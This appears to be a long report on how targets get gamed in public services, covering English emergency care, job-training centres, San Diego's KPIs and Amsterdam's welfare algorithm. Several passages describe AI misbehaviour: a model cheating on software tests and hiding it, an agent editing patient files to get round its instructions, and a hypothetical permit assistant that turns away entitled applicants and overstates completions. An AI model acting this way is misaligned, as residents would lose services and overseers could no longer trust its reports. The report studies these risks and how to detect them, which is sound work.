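Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports these figures and METR's conclusion that none of them is a robust measurement. The first and the last differ by a factor of about 24. Discarding the suspicious runs was not a neutral choice, because it also threw away data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains.

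A city could face the same problem if a reviewer doubted some of the applications that a permit agent reported as completed. As with the people who left at the screening page, the completion rate would depend on how the city counted the doubtful cases. If it left them out and they were mostly complicated, the rate would mainly reflect simpler applications. The city would have to check the doubtful cases individually to find out how well the agent handles them.

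METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. This is a reason for some caution, though OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a high cheating rate for its own product. METR also notes that the test prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Later, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

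### What is missing from real cities

None of this evidence comes from a city's own operations, and none of it documents a working dispatch system, traffic signal or public-service agent that learned to game its indicator. One reason may be that few cities have let such systems learn. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes two traffic-signal systems used widely around the world, SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust the lights according to rules that people wrote in advance. The survey describes the use of language-model agents in cities as still at an early stage.

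Researchers usually train the newer traffic signal controllers to reduce vehicle delay and queue length. These are sensible indicators, but they leave out pedestrians. A controller trained only on them is not rewarded for giving pedestrians more than the minimum crossing time allowed. Pedestrian waiting times at crossings would show whether this has happened anywhere, but vehicle detectors don't record them.

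The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety. A city would soon notice a highway ramp where nothing moved, but it could easily miss a crossing that had become five seconds slower, or a chatbot that had learned to end difficult conversations early, which raised its containment rate. Because an indicator looks healthy when the system is gaming it, officials would need some other source of information to suspect a problem, and a supplier would have little reason to publish the findings.

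Simulations can show that a mechanism works, and researchers can rerun them with one thing changed. The traffic experiment is strong evidence that a larger network can turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one. It can't show how often this happens on real roads, where drivers stuck on a ramp would sound their horns and phone the city. The human cases, Deutsche Bahn's cancelled trains and New York's closed complaints, prove that the kind of indicators cities use contain loopholes and that people use them under ordinary working conditions, but they don't show that software would find the same ones. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it seem reasonable to expect some gaming from an AI system given a poor indicator and enough freedom, though nobody has measured how much.

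### Hard limits and complete logs

Defenders of automation can reply that software is easier to control than staff. A city can tell a controller not to shorten drivers' breaks but can't be sure the controller will comply, whereas it can build scheduling software that is unable to produce a timetable with short breaks. On the highway ramp, a one-minute limit on waiting would have replaced an endless delay with a short one. Such limits work like the floors on stops and safety in the nine-unit example.

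This is a good argument, probably the strongest, for using software in jobs with clear legal limits. But someone has to think of the ramp before writing a rule about it. *Correlated Proxies* makes the general point that constraints move the difficulty from choosing the right reward to choosing the right constraints. Rules can also interact in unforeseen ways. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months. It looks neutral, but it may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

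An agent can break a rule in its instructions. The trial recruiter was instructed to invite only patients who met the criteria, but it invited others anyway. It could do this because it was allowed to edit patient files. Without that permission, it would have had to report 30 invitations or look for another workaround. A city should therefore prevent an agent from changing the records used to judge it, much as it wouldn't let a bus operator edit the location data. Limits on totals also need a shared control, because checking each refund separately won't catch five agents paying one passenger €150.

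Logs are the other advantage. An agent's operator can record every command, message and change to a file, whereas Der Spiegel learned why a dispatcher had cancelled a train only because it obtained an internal message. The operator can also often replay the same case with a different instruction, which a manager cannot do with a past shift. Ma and colleagues use these logs to find the step at which a workflow failed, repair the controls and run it again.

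A city that handles a million requests a year will need software to pick out the suspicious ones, and that software makes mistakes. Ling and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had left things out or played them down, and compared its judgements with people's on 92 decisions. The model agreed with people in 89% of cases overall, but in only 77% of those where an agent might have understated a problem. In those cases, it tended to miss violations.

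Reviewers can at least look for warning signs in an agent's written reasoning. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) scores that reasoning partly by whether it turns firm rules into flexible ones, such as when "strictly forbidden" becomes "usually required". If developers then train agents to avoid such phrases, the agents may stop writing them and still break the rules. Pan and colleagues similarly warned that their detectors would have to withstand a system that learns to get past them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol had already tried to hide what it had done. Logs are therefore most useful when the agent can't edit them and when someone also compares a sample with what happened on the street.

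## Whether targets do more good than harm

A city should abolish a target only if the service would do better without it, and gaming alone doesn't prove this. In the nine-unit example, the punctuality bonus at first improved the bus service even though the operator took resources away from stops and safety. To judge a real target, researchers have to estimate what it improved and damaged, compared with what would have happened without it. The best evidence comes from English emergency care, where researchers have documented gaming in detail and also studied whether patients benefited.

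### What improved in England

After the star ratings began in 2001, official figures improved greatly. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Ambulance services had an eight-minute target from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some still reached only 40% of life-threatening calls in time. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The consequences attached to the target seem to have mattered more than the target itself.

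Bevan and Hood also compare England with the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The comparison accounts for changes across the whole United Kingdom, but not for other changes in England alone. It also relies on figures reported by the hospitals themselves. Auditors who spot-checked 41 English trusts found errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

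Patients' accounts suggest that the improvement in emergency departments was real but smaller than reported. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. The share who reported staying longer fell by about a quarter, from 31% to 23%, while the official share fell by more than four-fifths, from 23% in 2002 to 4%. Patients can misremember, and someone kept in an ambulance outside may count that time when the hospital doesn't. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how far gaming offset the reported gains.

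### How to read a spike at a threshold

Much of the evidence of gaming consists of spikes in recorded times just inside a limit. To measure a spike, an analyst can fit a smooth curve to the times further from the limit and compare it with the records near the limit. Suppose the limit for ambulance responses is eight minutes, and the curve predicts 60 responses between seven and eight minutes and 50 between eight and nine, but the records show 95 and 15. About 35 responses have moved from just over the limit to just under it. The comparison doesn't show whether the ambulances really arrived sooner or someone changed the times.

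| Possible cause | What else the records should show |
|---|---|
| Staff round times off | Similar spikes at other round numbers |
| Staff speed up cases near the limit | Real changes in what they do at that point |
| Staff move cases to where the clock stops | Many transfers just before the limit, with little done afterwards |
| Staff falsify times | Conflicts with an independent record, or unusual final digits |

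A spike in results at the target can come from innocent rounding, or from staff speeding up cases, which may be exactly what the target was for. It can also come from ordinary routine. Bus drivers who are early wait at certain stops until the scheduled time, so many departures will be exactly on time even if nobody is paid for punctuality.

The "corrected" ambulance times left a gap only just after the limit, but the gap in emergency department times was wider. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 English departments between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a very large spike at four hours. The missing visits were spread from four hours to six hours and 40 minutes, too wide a range for rounding to explain. A large American hospital had no such spike.

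Gruber and colleagues tested for false times by looking at the last digit of each recorded length of stay. Without manipulation, the digits 0 to 9 should be about equally common. The test suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records, although it would miss anyone who carefully invented realistic times. Hospitals also had a strong reason to falsify more than they did. A hospital that missed the target, then 95%, in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Yet 23% of hospitals missed it by less than two percentage points in 2011/12.

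### Two searches for damage

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 English hospital trusts to look for harm from the four-hour target. They tested whether staff neglected unmeasured work and whether the figures made performance look better than it was. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

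A smaller study of 15 English departments over the same years had similar results (summarised in *Study*, Becker's Hospital Review). Admissions, deaths in the department and return visits within a week didn't change. But return visits that led to a hospital admission rose at first, which could mean that doctors had sent some patients home too early.

These results are compatible with the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe, because a few hospitals can keep patients in ambulances without changing a national average. Both studies are limited, however, because the target applied to every English hospital, which left no similar hospitals without it for comparison. Waiting-time records are also less reliable if staff have falsified some of them.

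Later data did show one distortion. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the deadline raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points among patients who left in the hour before the limit. Admission stops the clock, and the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so many were probably made just to meet the target. The deadline shortened stays by 21 minutes for the patients it affected but by seven minutes on average across all patients, so it affected only about a third of visits. The extra admissions therefore came to at most about 1.5% of visits, which is hard to see in totals because hospitals admitted 24% of visitors anyway.

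### Deaths near the four-hour limit

Gruber and colleagues also asked whether the deadline changed how many patients died. To estimate how long patients would have stayed without it, they grouped visits by length into ten-minute intervals and fitted a curve to those shorter than three hours or longer than six hours and 40 minutes. They then extended the curve across the gap. Patients who would have stayed past four hours without the deadline, but left before then because of it, left an average of 59 minutes sooner than estimated.

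Comparing death rates before and after the limit would be misleading, because patients who need longer stays tend to be sicker. When hospitals move some of them forward, the death rate just before four hours should rise even if nobody's care changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of every 100 patients who leave in that hour would have left then anyway and have a death rate of 2.5%. The other 30 would have stayed longer and have a rate of 3.5%. The expected rate for the whole group is

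0.7 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 3.5% = 2.8%

If the actual rate is 2.4%, the deadline has lowered it by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14%.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* found that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%, and the 2023 journal version reports the same figure. After a year, the reduction was about 3%, partly because more patients had died of other causes by then. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 more people survived at least 30 days in 2012/13 because of the target.

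The study's findings depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the deadline had no effect on patients who left within three hours. If doctors had neglected these patients to save time for others, the study would have missed the harm. Gruber and colleagues checked whether new arrivals waited unusually long when many earlier patients were close to the four-hour deadline. Those likely to need a long stay did, but those likely to leave within three hours didn't.

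The other assumption is that patients who were moved forward resembled those who would have stayed equally long but weren't moved. This is partly testable because a hospital can change when patients leave but not their age. Average age matched the prediction, but the moved patients had slightly worse medical histories. If anything, that difference would make the estimated reduction in deaths too small.

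Shorter waits explain the reduction in deaths better than extra admissions do. Deaths fell more for diagnoses where the deadline shortened stays more. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. The benefit was also concentrated in conditions where quick treatment matters, such as strokes and severe infections, while deaths from cancer didn't change. In a VoxEU column, the researchers call this strong evidence but don't claim that it proves the cause.

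The target therefore seems to have saved lives while causing admissions that did patients little good. Those admissions were expensive, and the deadline raised the cost of treatment over 30 days by about 5%. Assuming the benefit lasts only one year, Gruber and colleagues estimate that an extra year of life cost $43,000, slightly above the $28,000 to $42,000 they give as the British benchmark. If patients lived longer than that, each extra year cost less.

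A 14% reduction is still surprisingly large for a change of 21 minutes, and it applies only to patients near the limit. The clock started when patients entered the department, so the study couldn't count harm to people kept in ambulances. It also left out patients elsewhere in the hospital, such as the eye patients who lost their sight under a different target. Finally, it estimates the effect of dropping the deadline but keeping the staff and computer systems hospitals had acquired to meet it, not the effect of England never having had a target.

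Results from Australia are less clear. Researchers there followed 16 hospitals before and after the country introduced a similar four-hour rule. Open Forum reports that overcrowding fell but the effect on deaths within 30 days remained uncertain.

### What gaming cost a job-training programme

American job-training centres provide the best evidence of harm caused by gaming itself. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied centres that received federal money under the Job Training Partnership Act and could earn awards based on the share of trainees with jobs. Courty and Marschke summarise their work in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

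A centre had 90 days after a trainee's last day of training to report whether the trainee had a job. It could therefore report people with jobs at once and wait to see whether the others found work. This raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, although the training was the same.

Centres also chose which year's figures would include the trainees who were still unemployed. If a centre has already reported N people, of whom Nₑ have jobs, and the standard is S, the number of unemployed trainees it can add without missing the standard is

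n = Nₑ / S − N

Suppose a centre has reported 200 people, 130 of them with jobs, against a standard of 60%. It can report 16 more unemployed trainees and still meet the standard, leaving the rest for next year. If only 115 of the 200 have jobs, it has already missed the standard, so it does best to report everyone who is still unemployed so that they don't count against it next year. The records fit this pattern, as centres reported unemployed trainees sooner near the end of the year if they were doing either very well or very badly against the standard.

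If this had affected only the paperwork, officials could have corrected for it by expecting a higher rate. Courty and Marschke call such paperwork effects accounting manipulation, and reserve the word "gaming" for responses that also waste resources. They found signs of waste. Centres that timed their reports more strategically raised trainees' earnings less. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, at the end of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. Staff were probably spending time on the figures instead of on trainees. The comparison between centres is weaker evidence than the June pattern, because badly run centres may both train people poorly and manipulate their figures more.

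But all these centres had targets, so the study measures the harm from gaming and leaves open whether the programme would have done better without them. In one later case, removing a target made results worse. Officials dropped a target for the cost per trainee because they feared that it discouraged long courses. Marschke found that centres then offered more classroom vocational training, and that earnings gains fell because this was the least effective main kind of training as well as the longest and most expensive. The cost target had therefore been discouraging centres from offering poor courses.

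### What decides the balance

An indicator most needs to track its goal in the range where people will try to change it. In emergency care, for example, a study of more than five million English patients found one extra death for every 82 who waited six to eight hours for admission, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. Sicker patients may wait longer, so this doesn't prove that the waits caused the deaths, but it makes it more plausible that cutting such waits would help. Cutting a wait from 40 minutes to 20 would probably save far fewer lives, and a target at that level might do more harm because staff would have to rush nearly everyone.

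There also has to be room to improve without damaging something else, like the bus operator's three unused units. English hospitals found ways to do this. They introduced computer systems that tracked each patient's time, and most departments assigned staff to monitor it. About half of the reduction in stays came from starting treatment sooner.

Gaming usually comes first if it costs less than improvement, but a target can still do good if the opportunities run out. Suppose a permit office has to reduce late decisions by ten percentage points. It can get four of them almost for nothing by refusing untidy applications unread, and has to earn the other six by working faster. If each point of real improvement is worth 3 to residents and each gamed point costs them 2, the target brings a net gain of 6 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 10. For a target that asks for an improvement of T points, where gaming can supply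 the first c, each real point is worth b and each gamed point does harm h, the net gain is

b × (T − c) − h × c

which is positive when T is more than c × (1 + h/b). In the example, that is about 6.7 points. A gentler target of five points would do more harm than good, because the office would get most of it from refusals. If the city made half of those refusals impossible, an improvement of 3.4 points would be enough. It can't simply keep raising the target, though, because real improvements also run out, and people under pressure find new ways to game.

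In the example, gaming accounts for 40% of the reported improvement, and residents still benefit. In other cases, such as the eye department's delayed appointments, the harm from a small amount of gaming could outweigh all the benefits of the target.

Whether targets do more good than harm can also depend on what would have happened without them. If waits in England would have fallen anyway, the star ratings caused less of the improvement but still caused the gaming. Comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom suggests that waits for planned treatment wouldn't have fallen nearly as far without the ratings. There is no such comparison for emergency departments.

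### From hospitals to buses and permits

The hospital results apply best to city services where waiting itself does harm. A family that has lost its income needs its first benefit payment quickly, much as a stroke patient needs quick treatment, so a limit on waiting times could do good. An office could still meet the limit by refusing doubtful claims, so the city would also need to check refusals.

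Findings from emergency care apply less well to parking complaints. An emergency patient is physically present, and staff have to treat, admit or discharge them. A New York police officer at the switchboard could close a complaint while the car stayed where it was. Even a sensible target will mostly produce fake results when faking one takes a few seconds and achieving a real one takes an hour.

Bus and rail punctuality falls in between. Location data make arrival and departure times hard to falsify, and long delays clearly hurt passengers. But padding a timetable or cancelling a late train can cost an operator much less than fixing what causes the delays. At Deutsche Bahn, many delays come from overloaded and worn-out infrastructure that a dispatcher can't repair. A punctuality target is more likely to help on a route where the operator can prevent most delays, such as those caused by buses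 leaving the depot late.

The training centres' trick could work in any office that chooses when to record an outcome. A permit office that starts its clock only when it judges an application complete can delay the start by asking for another document. Recording every case at the same point removes that choice. The American programme eventually moved in this direction by measuring employment three months after training. Some centres seem to have responded with short-term help, such as transport allowances, that kept people in their jobs until the measurement date.

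Cities usually lack an outcome as clear as death, which the Office for National Statistics records independently of the hospitals. No agency records what happened to a passenger whose bus didn't stop. But a city can introduce a target at some depots a year before the others, which would give it a comparison that England didn't have. It can also adapt Gruber and colleagues' method to a deadline for permit decisions. Reviewers could re-examine a random sample of cases to see whether refusals issued just before the deadline were wrong more often than the mix of cases would predict. If they were, the deadline would be making decisions worse, and the city could weigh that against the time applicants had saved.

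## Evaluating a service in several layers

The New York police department's average closing time looked good until investigators stood on the street and watched what happened to the cars. A city can plan checks like this from the start. Multi-layer evaluation means judging a service by several kinds of evidence, collected by different people in different ways, instead of by its operating indicators alone. The city hopes that if someone games one kind of evidence, another kind will reveal it.

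### What counts as a layer

Layered evaluation doesn't seem to have a standard definition. Researchers who evaluate AI agents have proposed several schemes. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axes: technical performance, user experience, stability over time and fit with the setting. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) uses five, including safety and cost.

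Both schemes sort evidence by topic, which helps show what an evaluation leaves out. But a permit office could fill in every axis from one database that its own staff maintain. Who collects the evidence and how they collect it matter more for catching gaming. Sorting the evidence by source gives five layers.

| Layer | Method | Gaming it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating indicators | The office counts completions, waiting times and costs | Tricks that raise one count and worsen another | Anything that leaves all the counts looking good |
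| Checks that the records are true | Someone outside the office compares a random sample of records with independent evidence | False reports, altered times, cases closed without any work | Accurate figures that the office reached by turning people away |
| Outcomes for users | Researchers follow up everyone who tried to use the service, including those who gave up | Removing people from the denominator | Harm to people who never tried, or who don't know what they lost |
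| Distribution | Analysts break the same outcomes down by group and district | Neglecting the hardest cases to protect the average | Bad service that everyone gets equally |
| Independent review | Outsiders read complaints and appeals, decide some cases again and can stop the system | Bad rules, and harm that nobody thought to measure | Problems that nobody reports or that the office manages to hide |

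### A permit assistant, layer by layer

Suppose a city lets an AI assistant handle applications for residents' parking permits and instructs it to reach a completion rate of 90%. In one month, 1,200 people open the chat. The assistant tells 200 of them that they probably don't qualify, and they leave before the form opens. The other 1,000 start the form, and the assistant marks 920 of their applications as complete. The operating indicators show a completion rate of 92%, short waits and low costs. The office has issued fewer than 920 permits, but staff assume there is a backlog.

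An auditor draws 100 of the 920 applications at random and checks them for the required documents. Ten have no proof of address. The assistant had marked them complete and left a note to ask for the proof later. If 10% of all 920 lack a required document, only 828 were complete, and the real rate was 83%. With a sample of 100, the rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 87%, which is still below the target. The auditor finds no false entries about the 200 people who left, because the log accurately records what the assistant told them.

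The city has to contact those people to learn more. It phones 50 of them and finds that 20 were entitled to a permit, which suggests that 80 of the 200 were. If everyone who started the form was also entitled, and every complete application led to a permit, then 828 of 1,080 entitled people got one, or 77%. A satisfaction survey at the end of the form would have missed all 80. Passenger punctuality is a comparable measure for railways. For a complaint line, reopened cases and repeat contacts are easier to collect but provide only hints.

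Breaking the 77% down by district shows that in one district only 100 of 200 entitled people got a permit, compared with 728 of 880, or 83%, in the rest of the city. Many people there sublet and have no lease in their own name. These applicants rarely finish the form quickly, and the assistant had been steering them away.

A breakdown by district needs far more data than a citywide average. An estimate from 40 interviews can easily be off by 15 percentage points, and one from 400 by about five. A city that wants figures for each of ten districts to be as reliable as its citywide average therefore needs roughly ten times as many interviews.

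Without a breakdown, though, an overall completion rate can rise while the rate for every group falls. Suppose another office has 1,000 applicants, half with simple cases and half with complicated ones. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second finish, the overall rate is 70%. A year later, the office has discouraged many people with complicated cases, so 800 of its 1,000 applicants have simple ones. The completion rate has fallen to 88% for simple cases and 45% for complicated ones, but the overall rate has risen to 79%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Manheim gives it as a reason not to combine separate measures.

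Finally, a reviewer from outside the permit office reads the complaints and a random sample of conversations that ended early. The city's rules accept a landlord's letter as proof of address, but the assistant never mentioned this to people who were subletting. None of the indicators measured this. The reviewer suspends the assistant's power to tell people whether they qualify and orders the office to write to all 200.

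Someone has to read a chatbot's answers to evaluate it. New York's MyCity chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, according to Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, such as that employers could fire workers who reported harassment. An employer who believed this would probably have left the chat satisfied, and the conversation would have counted as a success in the containment rate.

### How much several checks can catch

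The permit assistant is an easy case for layering, because the example meets all four conditions that the argument needs:

- Different layers reveal different failures.
- Gaming that improves the results in one layer leaves a trace in another.
- Nobody optimises against the upper layers.
- Someone acts when the layers disagree.

The value of different layers is easiest to see with some arithmetic. If k checks each catch a share p of all gaming, and a miss by one says nothing about whether the others will miss too, together they catch

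1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Three checks that each catch half of the cases together catch 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) if they miss cases independently, but only 50%, the same as one check alone, if they always miss the same cases.

Real checks probably fall in between. Suppose 30% of all gaming happens before the assistant's log begins, and all three checks rely on the log. Each catches five-sevenths of the other 70%, which is still half of the total. If the checks are otherwise independent, together they catch 68% of all gaming. A fourth check of the log would add about one percentage point, and no number of such checks could catch more than 70%. A phone survey that caught half of the gaming that happens before the log begins would add 15 points.

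Manheim makes the same point about schools. Testing pupils in more subjects won't make the results more trustworthy if pupils can cheat on all the tests in the same way. A city should therefore find out which cases its current checks can't cover before paying for another one.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications involve gaming, and each of three independent checks catches half of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the honest applications. An investigator who follows up every flag will find about 44 of the 50 and open about 257 honest cases. An investigator who opens only cases flagged by at least two checks will find about 25 and open about 27 honest cases. A small team might prefer this rule, even though it misses half the gaming.

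### When gaming leaves no trace

Gaming an indicator often leaves evidence elsewhere because it uses up resources or harms someone. Manheim describes a company that rewards short-term sales. By tracking repeat sales and customer satisfaction, the company can find out early if its staff are pushing customers too hard. In the permit example, the people the assistant turned away could report this to the city.

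Some gaming is hard to detect because it does little harm to any one person. Adding slack to a timetable raises both train and passenger punctuality, and even a survey could miss it, because passengers may not realise that the journey used to be shorter. A manager who holds results down to get an easier target is even harder to catch, because passengers don't know what service they could have had.

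A city also can't evaluate tools it doesn't know its staff are using. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services, including local government. Several said that council staff secretly used ChatGPT and similar tools, sometimes with sensitive case notes. If one of these tools helps write a decision, the official record may contain only the decision and the name of the employee who signed it.

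### Upper layers as new targets

Critics of layering can object that every new measure can also be gamed. If the city pays the permit office according to the phone survey, the office will want to choose whom the city calls. If the city pays for equal results across districts, the office could achieve them by making service worse in the best district.

Combining the layers into one score doesn't solve this. If completion counts for half of the score, and user outcomes and distribution for a quarter each, an assistant that gains four points of completion can lose seven points of user outcomes and still raise its overall score. Manheim grants that combined measures make results easier to compare and reward. But he warns that they can make the goal incoherent, and that their complexity makes it harder for designers to see how people might game them.

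AI systems raise this problem even when nobody is paid. If developers retrain the assistant on reviewers' verdicts, it will learn to produce conversations that reviewers approve of, which may not be the ones that help people. Regularisation can limit how much its behaviour changes, but the city should also keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training.

Attaching no rewards to the upper layers would remove a reason to game them, but officials may then ignore them. A reasonable compromise is to let a bad result trigger an investigation instead of a fine. The head of the permit office will still want to avoid investigations, so this weakens the incentive to game the survey but doesn't remove it. The investigators will also look at more than the survey.

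### Acting when the layers disagree

Shukla proposes a way to detect disagreement automatically. The method measures how unusual a combination of results is, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the results normally move together. With two results, x and y, each expressed as standard deviations from its usual level, and a correlation ρ between them, the squared distance is

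D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose completion and user outcomes usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. In one month, completion is 1.5 standard deviations above its usual level and user outcomes are 1.5 below theirs. Neither result would be alarming by itself, but together they give D² = 22.5, far above 9.2, the level that normally distributed results would exceed only 1% of the time. If both had been 1.5 standard deviations above their usual levels, D² would be 2.5.

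In simulations of AI agents drifting from their goals, this method combined with adaptive limits raised an alarm after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits on each measure. It also cut false alarms from 4.5% to 0.9%. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single independent author and mostly from simulated faults. Cities would also have to adapt the method, because an agent produces thousands of log entries a day, while a quarterly survey produces four results a year, too few to establish what is normal.

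An alarm also has no effect unless someone has the time and authority to respond, and a city can have a long list of indicators that hardly anyone reads.

### Secrecy, chance and hindsight

Cities can also make the measures themselves harder to game. Manheim discusses four ways to do this, each with a cost.

Secrecy works because people can't aim at a measure they don't know. A city could send test applicants to the permit assistant without telling the office what they will ask. But staff gradually work out what the city is measuring, especially once rewards depend on it, so a secret measure works best if the city changes it after one use. Staff still have to understand the goal so they know what to work towards.

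Choosing the measure for a bonus at random makes gaming less profitable. Suppose a bus operator can earn a monthly punctuality bonus of €20,000 by padding its timetable, which costs it €5,000. If the city instead draws one of five measures at random each month and pays the bonus on that one, padding earns an average of €4,000, less than it costs. Hiring more drivers might improve all five measures, and would then earn the bonus whichever one the city draws. However, two equally good operators can receive different payments because of luck.

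Diversification, or using several measures, counters the neglect of attributes that would otherwise go unmeasured. Manheim argues that even crude measures can help. If a school measures only reading and arithmetic, also counting the hours of art lessons at least reduces the pressure to abolish those lessons. However, the evaluator has to work out how people could game each new measure, and staff may no longer know what to concentrate on.

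The city can also choose its measures after seeing what people did, which lets it discard any that were obviously gamed. But this also lets the official choosing the measures choose the winner. Manheim suggests announcing the full set beforehand, allowing only exclusions or changes in weight afterwards, and leaving the decision to an uninvolved third party. Choosing measures afterwards also delays feedback, which makes it less useful for learning.

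Keeping performance measures secret causes more problems for a city than for a private company. Residents have a right to know why they were refused a permit, and a contractor can't sensibly bid for a contract with unknown terms. A city can avoid many of these problems by publishing its measures and methods while keeping secret which cases it will check and when. Tax inspectors and restaurant inspectors already work like this, and few people consider it unfair.

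### San Diego's neglected indicators

The San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *Performance Audit of the City's Key Performance Indicators* (2025) reports that the city's basic layer of evaluation was weak and that the people above it rarely checked it. Departments choose and report their own KPIs. A central analytics department checks a KPI for accuracy only when it is new, and has the equivalent of one full-time employee for this work.

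Seven of the nine council offices answered the auditor's survey, and only one of the seven routinely used KPIs for budget or policy decisions, compared with nine of 27 departments. The annual budget principles called for a council committee to review performance data, but the auditor found no evidence of systematic reviews between fiscal years 2015 and 2025. Departments must explain the targets they miss. Of the 27 that missed at least one, six explained every miss, 13 explained some and eight explained none.

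Eleven audits since 2019 had already found faults in particular KPIs. One programme, which helps small local businesses win city contracts, reported exceeding its 20% target, but it had left out contracts for goods and services. Including them lowered the share to 12%. As with Deutsche Bahn's cancelled trains, leaving cases out of the denominator hid the problem.

Targets were also hard to compare, because a department that meets all its targets may have chosen easy ones. Departments met 48% of their targets on average, ranging from 0 to 100%. The purchasing department trained staff from other departments, and 91% of those trained said they had learned something, yet its target for the next year was 25%. General Services aimed for 90% of city vehicles to be electric or partly electric, and had reached 5%.

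Because the KPIs had so few consequences, departments had little reason to game them, but many of the KPIs were still inaccurate or irrelevant. Removing the pressure therefore isn't enough to make an indicator reliable. Some departments used their KPIs well. For example, when a survey showed that some library users found the buildings hard to access, the library started projects to fix this, and its scores improved.

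The City Attorney's Office has no KPIs and worries that some indicators could create an appearance of improper motives. This is a sensible objection to a target for convictions, but not to measuring how quickly the office answers requests for legal advice, as San Francisco does. San Diego's management agreed to all five of the auditor's recommendations, including a process for validating KPI data, due in January 2027, and an annual performance report to the council, due in October 2027.

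### What benchmarks and councils leave out

When a city buys an AI agent, the supplier's test results may not be an adequate substitute for these checks. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, using a language model whose classifications experts had validated. They looked for benchmarks that test connected tasks within a whole process, use realistic work, reflect public-sector requirements, and report cost and fairness as well as success. None met all the criteria, and the largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and the range of measures.

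Testing the whole process matters because harm can occur outside the decision. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research on the Dutch benefits scandal and on Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. That research found that officials had paid too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. The permit assistant caused harm before the form opened, so it would do well on a benchmark that tested only its decisions on finished forms.

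The criteria describe an ideal benchmark, deliberately without regard to how hard it would be to build. A city can still use a benchmark that fails one of them to rule out a poor product, but not to learn how the product will treat the city's own residents. In a separate review of 84 papers on evaluating agents, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that 83% used technical measures, 30% used measures centred on people, and only 5% followed any measure over time.

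Local governments don't necessarily fill these gaps. In the interviews by Lyu and colleagues, participants said that error rates, rework, backlogs and timeliness rarely came up in British councils' discussions of AI. Councils also gave little consideration to complaints, appeals, differences between groups, or people switching between channels. They usually described the benefits in hours saved, which are hard to turn into budget savings. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common this is, but the neglected items cover most of the upper layers.

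One participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary contained something completely different from the original, which she noticed because she read it. If she had not, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan, and a council that counted only the hours saved would have recorded a success.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

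Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Smart Check in several layers and then stopped using it. The algorithm screened welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find wrongdoing in a higher share of them.

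Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), in the first test, in 2022, the model still wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

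How biased a model looks depends on the measure of fairness. Investigative journalists had the city run tests for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The analysis gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
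| Share wrongly flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

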